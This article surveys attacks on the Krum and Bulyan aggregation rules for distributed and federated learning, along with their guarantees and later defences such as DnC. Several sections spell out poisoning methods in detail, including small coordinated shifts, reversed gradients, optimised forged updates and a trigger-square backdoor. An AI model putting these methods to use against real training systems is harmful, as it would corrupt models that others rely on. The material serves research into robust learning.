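# Attacks on the Krum and Bulyan aggregation rules, and the EPFL lab's answers

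## What Krum and Bulyan guarantee, and on what conditions

Krum and Bulyan are rules for combining the work of many computers that jointly train one machine-learning model, when some of the computers may be faulty or controlled by an attacker. The Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, published Krum in 2017 and Bulyan in 2018. Each rule came with a proof that training still works if there are few enough bad computers and the good computers' messages are accurate enough. Much of the later argument is about what "accurate enough" means.

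The usual arrangement has one server and n workers. The server holds the model's parameters, a list of d numbers, where d can run from tens of thousands into the billions. In each round the server sends the current parameters to every worker. Each worker draws a small random batch of training examples and computes a gradient, a vector of d numbers that estimates how the model's error changes with each parameter. Since a batch is only a sample, an honest gradient is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, which would take the whole distribution of data to compute. The server then turns the n vectors it has received into one by means of an aggregation rule F, and takes a step against the result:

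new parameters = old parameters − step size × F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Up to f of the n workers may be Byzantine, meaning they may send anything, through malfunction or malice. (The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors.) In the EPFL papers, the server is trusted and the attacker is omniscient. The attacker knows the aggregation rule, reads every honest gradient before choosing its own vectors, and coordinates all f Byzantine workers.

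The usual aggregation rule is the plain average, which a single Byzantine worker can control. Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter, and the four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which sum to 4.3. The attacker wants the average to be −3, so that the model moves the wrong way. It sends 5 × (−3) − 4.3 = −19.3, which brings the total to −15 and the average to −3. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that, under any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single worker that knows the other vectors can force any output it chooses.

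### Krum and its relatives

Outputting the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others is an obvious repair, but it works against only one Byzantine worker. If there are two or more, all but one send vectors far away, which pulls the average of the whole set toward them. The last one sends that average, and the rule selects it because no point has a smaller sum of squared distances to the set.

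Krum avoids this problem by ignoring distant vectors. The server scores each received vector by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then outputs the vector with the lowest score. In the five-worker example, with f = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The value −19.3 scores above 800, while 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, so Krum outputs 1.0.

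Krum needs n to be at least 2f + 3. Up to f of a vector's n − f − 2 neighbours may be Byzantine, so only n − 2f − 2 are certain to be honest, and that number has to be at least one.

Krum keeps one worker's vector in each round and discards the rest. Multi-Krum instead averages the m vectors with the best scores, where m can be as large as n − f − 2, and practitioners tend to prefer it.

Other rules treat each parameter separately instead of using distances between whole vectors. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed two of them in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n received values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. For the five numbers above, the median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean with one value dropped at each end is about 0.97.

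### The lab's own attack, and Bulyan

A year after Krum, the lab published an attack on it in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018). The attack exploits the fact that Krum compares vectors only by overall distance, which can be the same for a vector that is slightly off in every coordinate and one that is far off in a single coordinate.

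If two honest gradients in a model with a million parameters typically differ by 0.01 in each coordinate, the distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can submit a vector that equals the honest average except in one coordinate, where it is off by 7. The honest average is only about 7.1 from each honest gradient, so the forged vector is about √(7.1² + 7²) ≈ 10 from each. Its distance therefore looks normal, even though the error in that one coordinate is 700 times the typical difference. In general, the error that can be hidden this way grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of parameters.

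The adversary averages the honest gradients, adds a number γ to one coordinate, and searches for the largest γ at which the rule still selects the result. All f Byzantine workers then send that same vector. The duplication helps against Krum because copies are at distance zero from one another. When n = 2f + 3, a forged vector's score counts its distances to f + 1 neighbours, of which f − 1 are copies, so only two distances to honest gradients enter the score. By the paper's rough estimate, this widens the adversary's leeway by a further factor of √f.

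The experiments used two standard image-recognition tasks. On MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, there were 27 Byzantine workers and 30 honest ones, and the attack lasted only for the first 50 rounds. Under Krum, the model was still useless 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs, there were 18 Byzantine workers and 21 honest ones, and the attack never stopped. Krum lost 33% of its accuracy by round 1,000. The learning rate mattered a good deal. In a milder MNIST setting, with 9 Byzantine workers among 39, Krum failed at an initial learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, although the model then learned slowly.

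The attack is consistent with the proof that training with Krum converges, as El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out. A neural network's error surface has many points where the gradient vanishes, and the attack steers training to one that gives a very poor model.

Bulyan adds a check on every coordinate. The server runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen vector from the pool each time, until it has selected n − 2f vectors. Then, for each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. With n = 25 and f = 5, it selects 15 vectors and averages five values per coordinate. Each averaged value is at least as close to the median as the 2f values the server drops, and at least f of those came from honest workers. An outlier is therefore dropped when the other values are close together.

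The price is a stricter limit on f. Bulyan needs n to be at least 4f + 3, so 25 workers can include at most 5 Byzantine ones, where Krum allows 11. (The 2018 description has a small arithmetical slip here: the last run of Krum has only 2f + 1 vectors left to choose from, two short of Krum's minimum. The lab's *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) selects n − 2f − 2 vectors, which removes the shortfall.)

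Bulyan bounds the expected gap between its output and any honest gradient in every coordinate. The bound is of order σ/√d, where σ is the standard deviation of a whole honest gradient and d is the number of coordinates. When the noise spreads evenly over the coordinates, that is about the size of one honest worker's ordinary error, so the attacker gains little from poisoning one parameter. The proof relies on that even spread, because it gets from the whole vector to one coordinate by dividing by √d. The bound also allows errors of σ/√d in all d coordinates at once, which add up to a vector of length σ.

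Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest gradients, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, when 9 of the 39 workers were Byzantine and used the attack Bulyan was designed to resist.

### The resilience property

The convergence proofs for both rules rest on a property that Blanchard and colleagues call (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Write G for a random honest gradient and g for its mean, the true gradient. The honest workers draw their gradients independently from the same distribution, and the Byzantine workers choose up to f vectors in full knowledge of the others. The rule's output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if two things hold wherever the Byzantine vectors stand in the list:

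- (i) ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0
- (ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, a linear combination of products E‖G‖^r₁ · E‖G‖^r₂ · …, with exponents that sum to r, bounds E‖F‖^r from above.

E stands for the expected value, ‖·‖ for the length of a vector, and ⟨·,·⟩ for the inner product, which is positive when two vectors form an angle of less than 90°. Clause (ii) controls the size of the output so that the attacker cannot disrupt training with rare but enormous steps.

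Clause (i) requires the output to point, on average, the same way as the true gradient. If a rule has the property, then, no attack can turn its average update against the true gradient. If such an attack succeeds against Krum, some assumption behind Krum's proof must have failed.

El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019) note in *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that the property is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. Training may still converge without it, but there is no longer a proof that it will.

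### The variance condition

Krum does not have this property unconditionally. The proof needs the honest gradients to be accurate relative to the length of the true gradient:

2 · c(n, f) · variance < ‖g‖²

where the variance is E‖G − g‖², summed over all d coordinates, and

c(n, f) = n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2).

The proof has two cases. If Krum selects an honest vector, the only error is that vector's noise. If it selects a Byzantine vector, that vector's score is no higher than any honest vector's. An honest vector's score cannot be very large, even if some of its neighbours are Byzantine, because at least one of its f + 1 non-neighbours is honest and every neighbour is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest vectors, which depend only on the noise, can thus be used to bound every other distance in the proof. Krum's expected output therefore lies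 within √(2c · variance) of g. If that radius is smaller than the length of g, the expected output points within 90 degrees of g.

Dividing through by ‖g‖² gives a handier form. The variance-norm ratio, which is the variance of the honest gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient, must stay below 1/(2c). For 25 workers the constant works out like this:

| Byzantine workers f | 2c | Minimum length of the true gradient, in standard deviations of an honest gradient |
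|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 127 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 32.4 |
| 11 | 3,438 | 58.6 |

This condition is hard to meet. With f = 5, the largest value Bulyan allows, the true gradient has to be more than eleven times as long as the typical error of an honest worker. With f = 11, the largest value Krum allows, it has to be almost 59 times as long. The requirement rises steeply as f approaches 11 because the denominator n − 2f − 2 falls to 1. The lab applies the same condition to Bulyan as to Krum because Bulyan builds its output from vectors that Krum has selected.

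Workers can reduce the noise with larger batches, because averaging over b examples divides the variance by b. But the required batch size grows quickly with f. If batches of 100 examples just satisfy the condition at f = 5, each worker needs about 2,700 examples per round at f = 11.

Some of this severity comes from the proof rather than from Krum. The formula gives 2c = 50 for 25 workers even when none are Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would suffice, and it does. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the squared distance between Krum's output and the average of the honest vectors by 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the spread of those vectors, for a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour. The honest average equals g in expectation, so clause (i) follows with this factor in place of 2c. For 25 workers, the factor drops from 127 to 8 at f = 5, and from 3,438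 to 28 at f = 11. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) lowers the leading 6 to about 5.8.

They also present their result for Multi-Krum as the first proof that it is robust. This seems true only under the newer definition of robustness, because El-Mhamdi, who is also an author of the newer paper, and Guerraoui had published a proof of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience for Multi-Krum seven years earlier.

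Even with a better constant, the condition gets harder to meet as training succeeds. Near a minimum the true gradient shrinks towards zero, while the noise from random batches generally does not. Each time the gradient's length halves, the variance-norm ratio quadruples, and workers need batches four times as large to compensate. Later attacks exploit this weakness, and the lab went on to measure how often real training runs meet the condition.

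The 2017 convergence theorem by Blanchard and colleagues concludes that the gradient tends to zero, but it assumes that the variance condition holds at every point the parameters might visit. At an exact minimum, that condition would hold only if the gradients had no noise. They recognized this problem, so they interpret the theorem as showing only that training reaches an "almost flat" basin, where the gradient's norm is at most √(2c · variance). Inside that basin, the Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice, and the proof does not limit where they can move the model within it.

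## Two attacks of 2019: small shifts and reversed directions

Bulyan stops an attacker from hiding one large error in one coordinate, but its bound still allows a modest error in every coordinate at once. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, presented an attack that exploits this. They argued that an attacker can do harm without changing any parameter a lot, and observed that earlier attacks and defences had assumed otherwise. A second attack, from the University of Illinois, made Krum and the coordinate-wise median output updates that point the wrong way.

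### A small shift in every coordinate

For each coordinate, the attacker works out the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values. All f Byzantine workers then send

forged value = μ + z · σ

with the same z in every coordinate. At z = 1 no single value looks odd, since about one honest worker in six is further out on the same side. The difference is that honest errors vary from round to round and largely cancel, while the forged error always has the same sign and adds up.

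To see how large a shift does damage, Baruch and colleagues first applied it to every worker, with no defence on the server, using the same two image tasks as the Bulyan paper. A shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. At one standard deviation, accuracy fell to 82.4% and 20.9%. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to noise, since workers' updates vary more on the harder task and a standard deviation is therefore a bigger shift.

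The paper's method for finding the largest z that a defence won't catch is to make the forged value the median. Since the Byzantine workers are a minority, they need some honest workers whose values lie even further out. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs two such honest workers. The preprint's z is 1.75, which 2 in 50 values from a normal distribution exceed on average. But only the 26 honest values follow that distribution, and on average just one of them exceeds 1.75. The correct fraction is 2 in 26, which gives z ≈ 1.43.

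The NeurIPS version of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) appears to use the correct count. One of its reviews gives the fraction as (n − f − s)/(n − f), where s is the number of honest workers needed. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) cite the paper for the same formula in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*.

Neither formula explains the experiments very well. For 10 Byzantine workers among 51, the honest-only formula gives z ≈ 0.3 and the preprint's gives 0.5, yet the main CIFAR-10 experiment used z = 1 with about the same number of Byzantine workers. The attack can still work at this larger z because it doesn't need to make a forged value the median. The trimmed mean in these experiments averages the n − 2f values nearest the median, which usually still include forged values shifted by one standard deviation.

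Krum fails for a different reason. Two honest gradients each have their own noise, so the squared distance between them is about twice the variance of one honest gradient. The forged vector has a shift but no noise, so its squared distance from an honest gradient is about 1 + z² times the variance. At z = 1, it is no further from the honest vectors than they are from one another, and its identical copies are at distance zero. With 10 Byzantine workers among 51, Krum scores each vector on its 39 nearest neighbours. In units of the variance, an honest vector scores about 39 × 2 = 78. A forged vector has nine copies and 30 honest vectors as neighbours, so it scores about 30 × 2 = 60, and Krum selects it.

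When z is below 1, the forged vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, so a single worker sending it can be enough against Krum, as Baruch and colleagues point out. With 5% of the workers corrupt, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Krum dropped by 33%.

Bulyan has the same weakness because its first stage runs Krum repeatedly. In the example above, Krum selects a forged copy in each of the first nine runs. The second stage takes a median over a smaller set, in which the forged vectors have a larger share. The MNIST experiment had 12 Byzantine workers among 51, the most that Bulyan allows, and Bulyan's first stage selects 27 vectors. If all 12 forged vectors are selected, their share rises from 24% to 44%, though the preprint gives a figure of up to 48%. Bulyan's check on each coordinate gives little protection here because the forged values are close to the median and match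 one another.

The attacker doesn't have to see any honest worker's gradient, because the corrupted machines hold data from the same distribution as everyone else's and can compute real gradients to estimate μ and σ. With ten machines, the error in the estimated mean adds only about a tenth of the variance to the forged vector's squared distances. Its Krum score rises from 60 to about 63, still well under 78. This makes the attack more practical than one that requires omniscience, at least where all workers draw from the same distribution. However, a NeurIPS reviewer complained that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 attackers were omniscient, and that if they were, the experiments did not support this claim.

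### The results, and why averaging came out best

The CIFAR-10 comparison had 20% corrupt workers and z = 1. Baruch and colleagues report accuracy drops of 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These drops must be relative to the 59.6% the model reached without an attack, because accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%. The last column of the table gives the expected shift in each rule's output when 10 of 51 workers are Byzantine and the honest values are normally distributed.

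| Aggregation rule | Reported drop | Accuracy left | Expected shift per coordinate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% | 1.0 |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% | 0.2 |

The order is the same in both columns. The Krum figure is also close to the 20.9% accuracy in the earlier test, in which every worker shifted by one standard deviation. This would be expected if Krum picked a forged vector in nearly every round.

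Averaging does best because it dilutes the forged values with all the honest ones. In this attack, the other rules discard the honest values that would have balanced the forged ones. On MNIST, with 12 corrupt workers and z = 1.5, the ranking from worst to best was again Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean and averaging.

Averaging is still not a defence, since a single Byzantine worker can set the average to any value. For an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses, Baruch and colleagues suggest assigning one worker to a crude attack on the average while the others send the shifted vector. The crude attack succeeds if the server averages, and the shifted vectors succeed if the server uses a robust rule that discards the crude one.

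The experiments were small. A NeurIPS reviewer called them oversimplified, with small datasets and one fixed set-up, and the CIFAR-10 model was weak even without an attack, at 59.6% accuracy. The abstract of the NeurIPS version by Baruch and colleagues adds CIFAR-100, a similar task with 100 classes, and reports that fewer than 25% of the workers could cut accuracy by 50% on all three datasets. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) reports the same effect on MNIST. With z = 1.5 and 30% Byzantine workers, accuracy under both Krum and trimmed mean dropped significantly after the early rounds.

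The attacker could use the same room for small changes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. In one experiment, the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image. Under Krum, Bulyan and trimmed mean, the MNIST model gave the attacker's chosen answer for practically every image with the square, and lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of such images, and ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%. A server operator who didn't know what accuracy to expect might well not notice the drop. Plain averaging mostly resisted this backdoor on CIFAR-10, but a stronger version on MNIST worked against it every time.

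### Reversing the direction

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes the forged vector in both attacks as the average honest gradient plus a multiple of an attack vector. In *A Little Is Enough*, the attack vector consists of the standard deviations, and in the Illinois attack it is the average honest gradient with its sign reversed.

The attack works because an update can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. Suppose a rule guarantees an output within a distance of 1 from the true gradient. If the true gradient has length 5, every allowed output reduces the model's error, provided the step is small enough. If it has length 0.5, the allowed outputs include its exact opposite. The true gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, so a fixed bound on distance eventually permits a reversal. *Fall of Empires*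 (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) therefore argued that defences should guarantee the sign of the inner product between the output and the true gradient.

In the reversed-direction attack, every Byzantine worker sends −ε times the mean of the honest gradients, for some positive ε. Against Krum, ε should be small, so that the forged vector lies just across the origin from the honest mean. If the true gradient is also short compared with the noise, the forged vector sits well inside the cloud of honest vectors.

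Their one-parameter example has six honest workers, which send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5. The mean is about 0.217. Three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, Krum scores each value by its four nearest neighbours:

- For −0.1, the neighbours are the two other copies, 0 and 0.02. The score is 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244.
- For 0, the best-placed honest value, they are 0.02 and the three copies of −0.1. The score is 0.0004 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.0304.

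Every other honest value scores even higher, so Krum outputs −0.1 and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Three of the honest runner-up's four neighbours are Byzantine workers, and each adds to its score.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and averaged ten runs of each setting. Xie and colleagues began the attack after training had made some progress. With 11 Byzantine workers, the most Krum is designed to tolerate, training under Krum failed at small values of ε and at ε = 1, but Krum withstood the attack at ε = 10. Blanchard and colleagues had not found this weakness in 2017 because they tested a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which Krum rejects.

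The earlier estimate of distances gives a rough idea of when Krum selects the forged vector. With 25 workers and f = 11, Krum counts 12 neighbours, and only two of a forged vector's neighbours are honest, as in the lab's own attack on Krum. An honest vector has at most 11 forged neighbours and usually at least one honest one. On this estimate, Krum selects the forged vector whenever the true gradient is shorter than about 3.3/(1 + ε) standard deviations of an honest gradient. This limit is 3 standard deviations at ε = 0.1, 1.7 at ε = 1, and 0.3 at ε = 10. With 5 Byzantine workers, the most that Bulyan would allow, the limit at ε = 0.1 falls to about 1.1, so the attack depends a good deal on Krum running at its maximum f.

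The coordinate-wise median fails at the other end of the scale. If 12 of 25 workers send values below all 13 honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. When the noise is large compared with the true gradient, that value often has the wrong sign. Training with the median failed for positive ε and stalled even when the Byzantine workers sent zeros.

Plain averaging again withstands the version of the attack that defeats Krum. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that when ε is below n/f − 1, the attack shortens the average but does not reverse its direction. With 11 Byzantine workers among 25, the limit is about 1.27. The average therefore keeps its direction at ε = 0.1, with roughly half its normal length, and reverses at ε = 10.

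Xie and colleagues did not test Bulyan. They remark only that it might share Krum's flaws because it is built on Krum.

### Is the guarantee of the wrong kind?

*Fall of Empires* also contains a theorem about Krum, but it does not cover the paper's own experiments. It takes the case n = 2f + 3 and proves that Krum selects the forged vector if the number of honest workers exceeds

2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2

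along with some conditions on how the honest gradients spread. At ε = 0.1 this comes to 884, so the theorem needs at least 885 honest workers and 882 Byzantine ones. At ε = 1 it still needs more than 20. The experiments succeeded with 14. Xie and colleagues say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, which is fair enough, but it means that the evidence for attacks on a system of ordinary size comes from the experiments and the small example.

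Xie and colleagues' larger claim is that earlier guarantees are of the wrong kind, because they bound distance when they should constrain direction. This seems right for the median, since the analysis by Yin and colleagues bounds the error of the result but does not guarantee the direction of each step. It is wrong for Krum, because the first clause of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience is about direction and is stricter than the definition that Xie and colleagues propose in its place. Their definition requires only that the expected inner product not be negative, so a rule that always outputs zero would satisfy it without training anything.

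Krum's proof requires the variance condition, and the attack works where that condition fails. In the one-parameter example, the honest values have a variance of about 0.033 and a squared mean of about 0.047, so the variance-norm ratio is 0.71. For n = 9 and f = 3, the 2017 proof allows a ratio of at most 1/126, or about 0.008, which the example exceeds roughly 90-fold. Later work proved a smaller factor for a slightly altered Krum, which loosens the limit, but the example still exceeds it more than eightfold.

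The theorem has the same problem. One of its conditions is that any two honest gradients differ by at least ε times the length of their mean. The expected squared distance between two honest gradients is twice their variance, so the variance-norm ratio must be at least ε²/2, which is 0.005 at ε = 0.1. With 885 honest and 882 Byzantine workers, Krum's guarantee allows a ratio of only about 0.0006, even with the smaller factor. Algebra shows that, for every ε, the ratio is more than eight times what Krum's guarantee allows wherever the theorem applies.

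Xie and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. In their introduction, they promise to defeat both rules "even when the assumptions and theorems presented in these papers are valid", which cannot be true of their Krum theorem. Later they write that they do not consider the earlier guarantees wrong, and they discuss the variance condition themselves, objecting that no one can rely on it near a minimum.

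That is the better argument, and it also applies to *A Little Is Enough*. With 10 Byzantine workers among 51, the 2017 condition requires the true gradient to be about 20 times as long as the standard deviation of an honest gradient. A shift one standard deviation long is far too short to reverse such a gradient. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the paper's message, that defences fail outside their working hypothesis, was "somehow a tautology", and wanted more analysis of what was wrong with the hypothesis. The published abstract does put the variance first, and reports that even on MNIST it is high enough for the attack.

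It would be a tautology only if real training normally met the condition. But the Illinois attack began after training had made some progress, when gradients tend to be shorter. Training cannot stay in the early rounds, where the proof might apply. An operator who picked Krum for its proof would have had no protection in these experiments, even though the proof is correct.

The objection does not apply to every defence of the time, although Baruch and colleagues claimed to defeat them all. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether Baruch's attack would defeat DRACO, a 2018 method that gives workers overlapping computations and makes no assumption about the attack.

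Later researchers continued to define robustness by distance. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if the expected squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most a constant times the fraction of Byzantine workers times the spread of the honest vectors. This bound rules out a reversal when the spread is small enough relative to the true gradient, and the honest workers can reduce the spread by changing what they send.

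## Attacks built for federated learning, and how realistic they are

The attacks of 2019 hid in the noise that random batches create. In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals keep their own data and send only model updates to a server. This gives an attacker more room to hide, because clients' data differ, and their updates would therefore differ even if every client used all of its data in every round. Larger batches don't reduce these differences, and the proofs for Krum and Bulyan don't cover them, because they assume that all honest gradients come from the same distribution.

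A server with many clients also uses only some of them in each round, so the number of malicious clients varies between rounds. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random. Krum tolerates three malicious clients among ten. The server draws two on average, but about 11% of draws contain four or more.

A malicious client usually knows less, though. It receives the current model and has its own data, but it doesn't normally see the other clients' updates and may not know which aggregation rule the server uses.

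### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem that the attacker solves again in each round. Without an attack, each parameter would move up or down. The attacker writes these directions as a list s of +1s and −1s, and chooses the forged updates that maximise

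s · (new model without the attack − new model with the attack)

The attacker gains by making a parameter end up lower if it was about to rise, and higher if it was about to fall.

Against Krum, the attacker takes the model the server last sent out and moves every parameter by the same amount in the wrong direction. The attacker starts with a large amount and halves it until Krum selects the forged vector. The other malicious clients send near-copies of this vector, which lower its score. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker sends values just beyond the most extreme honest value on the harmful side of each coordinate.

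The main experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The data were skewed: on MNIST, about half of the images of each digit went to one tenth of the clients. Under Krum, a neural network's error rate rose from 0.11 to 0.77 when the attacker saw every honest update, and to 0.75 when it knew only the updates its own 20 clients would have sent if they were honest. With this partial knowledge, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.14 under trimmed mean and from 0.06 to 0.28 under the median. Sending random noise or training on wrong labels had no effect on Krum.

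Partial knowledge is nearly enough because the attacker mainly needs to know whether each parameter is increasing or decreasing. In a test with trimmed mean, the attacker used its own clients to infer this correctly for 76% of the parameters.

Fang and colleagues attacked Bulyan with the vectors they had built for Krum, rather than designing a separate attack. The test used logistic regression, a simpler model than a neural network. With 20 malicious clients in 100, which is within Bulyan's limit, its error rose from 0.14 to 0.36 when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 0.38 with full knowledge. Krum's error rose from 0.14 to 0.72 and 0.80 in the same setting, so Bulyan blocked a good part of the attack but far from all of it.

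The attack carried over less well to rules of a different type. Vectors built for Krum raised the error of trimmed mean only from 0.12 to 0.15, and vectors built for trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. The researchers also tested a defence in which the server discarded updates that worsened the model's results on 100 held-out images, but Krum's error still reached 0.48.

They also argue that the published guarantees hold under their attack but are a poor guide to how the rules perform in practice. The guarantees for the median and trimmed mean are asymptotic: they describe how the error shrinks as the data grow, ignoring constant factors. With k examples per client, errors of 1/√k and 100/√k count as the same, although the second is a hundred times larger. This is a fair point about asymptotic guarantees in general, but Yin and colleagues proved theirs for workers whose data come from one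 distribution, so the guarantees may not have applied to these skewed data at all.

Krum's guarantee includes an explicit constant. With 20 Byzantine workers among 100, the variance condition in the 2017 proof requires the true gradient to be at least about 36 times as long as the standard deviation of an honest gradient. Later work uses a smaller factor, which lowers the requirement to 2.8 times.

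### Four attackers, by what they know

In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sort attackers into four types by whether they see the honest updates and whether they know the aggregation rule. Each of their attacks shifts the average of the honest updates the attacker knows in a harmful direction. The attacks differ in how the attacker chooses the size of the shift.

An attacker who knows the rule can tailor the shift to it, by simulating the rule and finding the largest shift that it still accepts. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can only stay near the honest updates, on the theory that any robust rule will reject outliers. There are two versions of this:

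- Min-Max keeps the forged update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- Min-Sum adds up the forged update's squared distances to all honest updates, and keeps the total no higher than the largest such total for an honest update.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, lost on CIFAR-10 when 10 of the 50 clients were malicious. The main figures are for an attacker that did not see the honest clients' updates, and the figures in brackets are for one that did.

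| Attack | Knows the rule? | Krum | Multi-Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | yes | 19.8 (21.8) | 11.2 (12.6) | 11.8 (12.3) |
| Tailored | yes | 43.1 (43.6) | 35.3 (36.8) | 34.6 (45.6) |
| *A Little Is Enough* | no | 18.1 (9.9) | 19.7 (20.5) | 30.0 (33.8) |
| Min-Max | no | 13.7 (17.4) | 31.7 (27.8) | 40.6 (35.5) |
| Min-Sum | no | 30.2 (30.1) | 30.4 (30.8) | 41.1 (44.5) |
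| *Accuracy with no attack* | | 53.5 | 67.6 | 66.9 |

The tailored attack reduced Krum's accuracy to about 10%, no better than random guessing among ten classes, even when only 5% of the clients were malicious.

The paper's introduction makes the new attacks look somewhat stronger than they are. It lists losses supposedly caused by attackers who can't see the honest updates: 11.8 for the attack by Fang and colleagues, 30.0 for *A Little Is Enough*, and 45.6 and 44.5 for the two new types. These figures are for Bulyan, and the last two come from attackers who did see the honest updates. Without seeing them, the tailored attack causes a loss of 34.6 and Min-Sum 41.1. The new attacks still do more damage than the old ones, but by a smaller margin.

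Oddly, an attacker who couldn't see the honest updates did better against Bulyan without knowing the aggregation rule. Chance may explain part of this, since each figure averages only three runs. Min-Max also did about four points better against Multi-Krum when it had less information, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute that difference to randomness.

All clients in this experiment had data from the same distribution, so the losses didn't depend on differences between clients. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters where each client holds one person's writing, Multi-Krum lost 79.5 of its 86.6 points to a Min-Max attacker who saw no honest updates. Plain Krum lost at most 8.0 of its 69.3 points to attackers with the same limited view. The honest updates were so spread out that forged updates could lie far from all of them, and Krum rejected the ones that did.

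Partial participation helped the defender. When only 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients took part in each round, the tailored attack without access to honest updates lowered Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points instead of 43.1, and Multi-Krum's by 14.4 instead of 35.3. Bulyan's loss fell only to 27.9 points. Bulyan needs at least eleven clients to tolerate two malicious ones, the average number per round, so ten were too few.

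### A defence that looks for a common direction

The same paper proposes a defence called divide-and-conquer, or DnC. Forged updates have to push in a common direction to move an average. The server therefore finds the direction along which the received updates vary most, discards the updates that lie furthest out along it, and averages the rest. It finds this direction using a random sample of 10,000 coordinates to keep the computation manageable.

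In theory, DnC lets the server separate malicious updates from benign ones if the means of the two groups are far enough apart. With 20% malicious clients, the gap has to be about 5.5σ, where σ² bounds the variance of the updates along any single direction. How far an attacker can move Krum's output depends instead on the variance summed over all coordinates, which can be much larger.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC with an adaptive attack, one designed against this particular defence. The attacker knew the method and saw every honest update, but couldn't predict which coordinates the server would sample. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the attack lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for Multi-Krum under the attack tailored to it. The attack on DnC searched only for the best size of shift along a fixed direction, so a more sophisticated one might do more damage.

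DnC failed on FEMNIST. Attackers who could see the honest updates cut accuracy from 86.6% by up to 79.3 points, because the clients differ so much that their honest updates don't share a direction. Attackers who couldn't see those updates reduced accuracy by at most 12.7 points.

### How many attackers are realistic?

All of these experiments gave the attacker a large share of the clients, usually 20%. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is unrealistic for systems in use. Two of its four authors had devised the 2021 attacks, and the other two worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to have 25% of the clients.

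"Back to the Drawing Board" puts the practical limit for model poisoning at about 0.01% of clients, because the attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it. For data poisoning, in which the attacker only feeds false training data to the device, it puts the limit at 0.1%. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to compromise at the paper's estimate of $25 per device.

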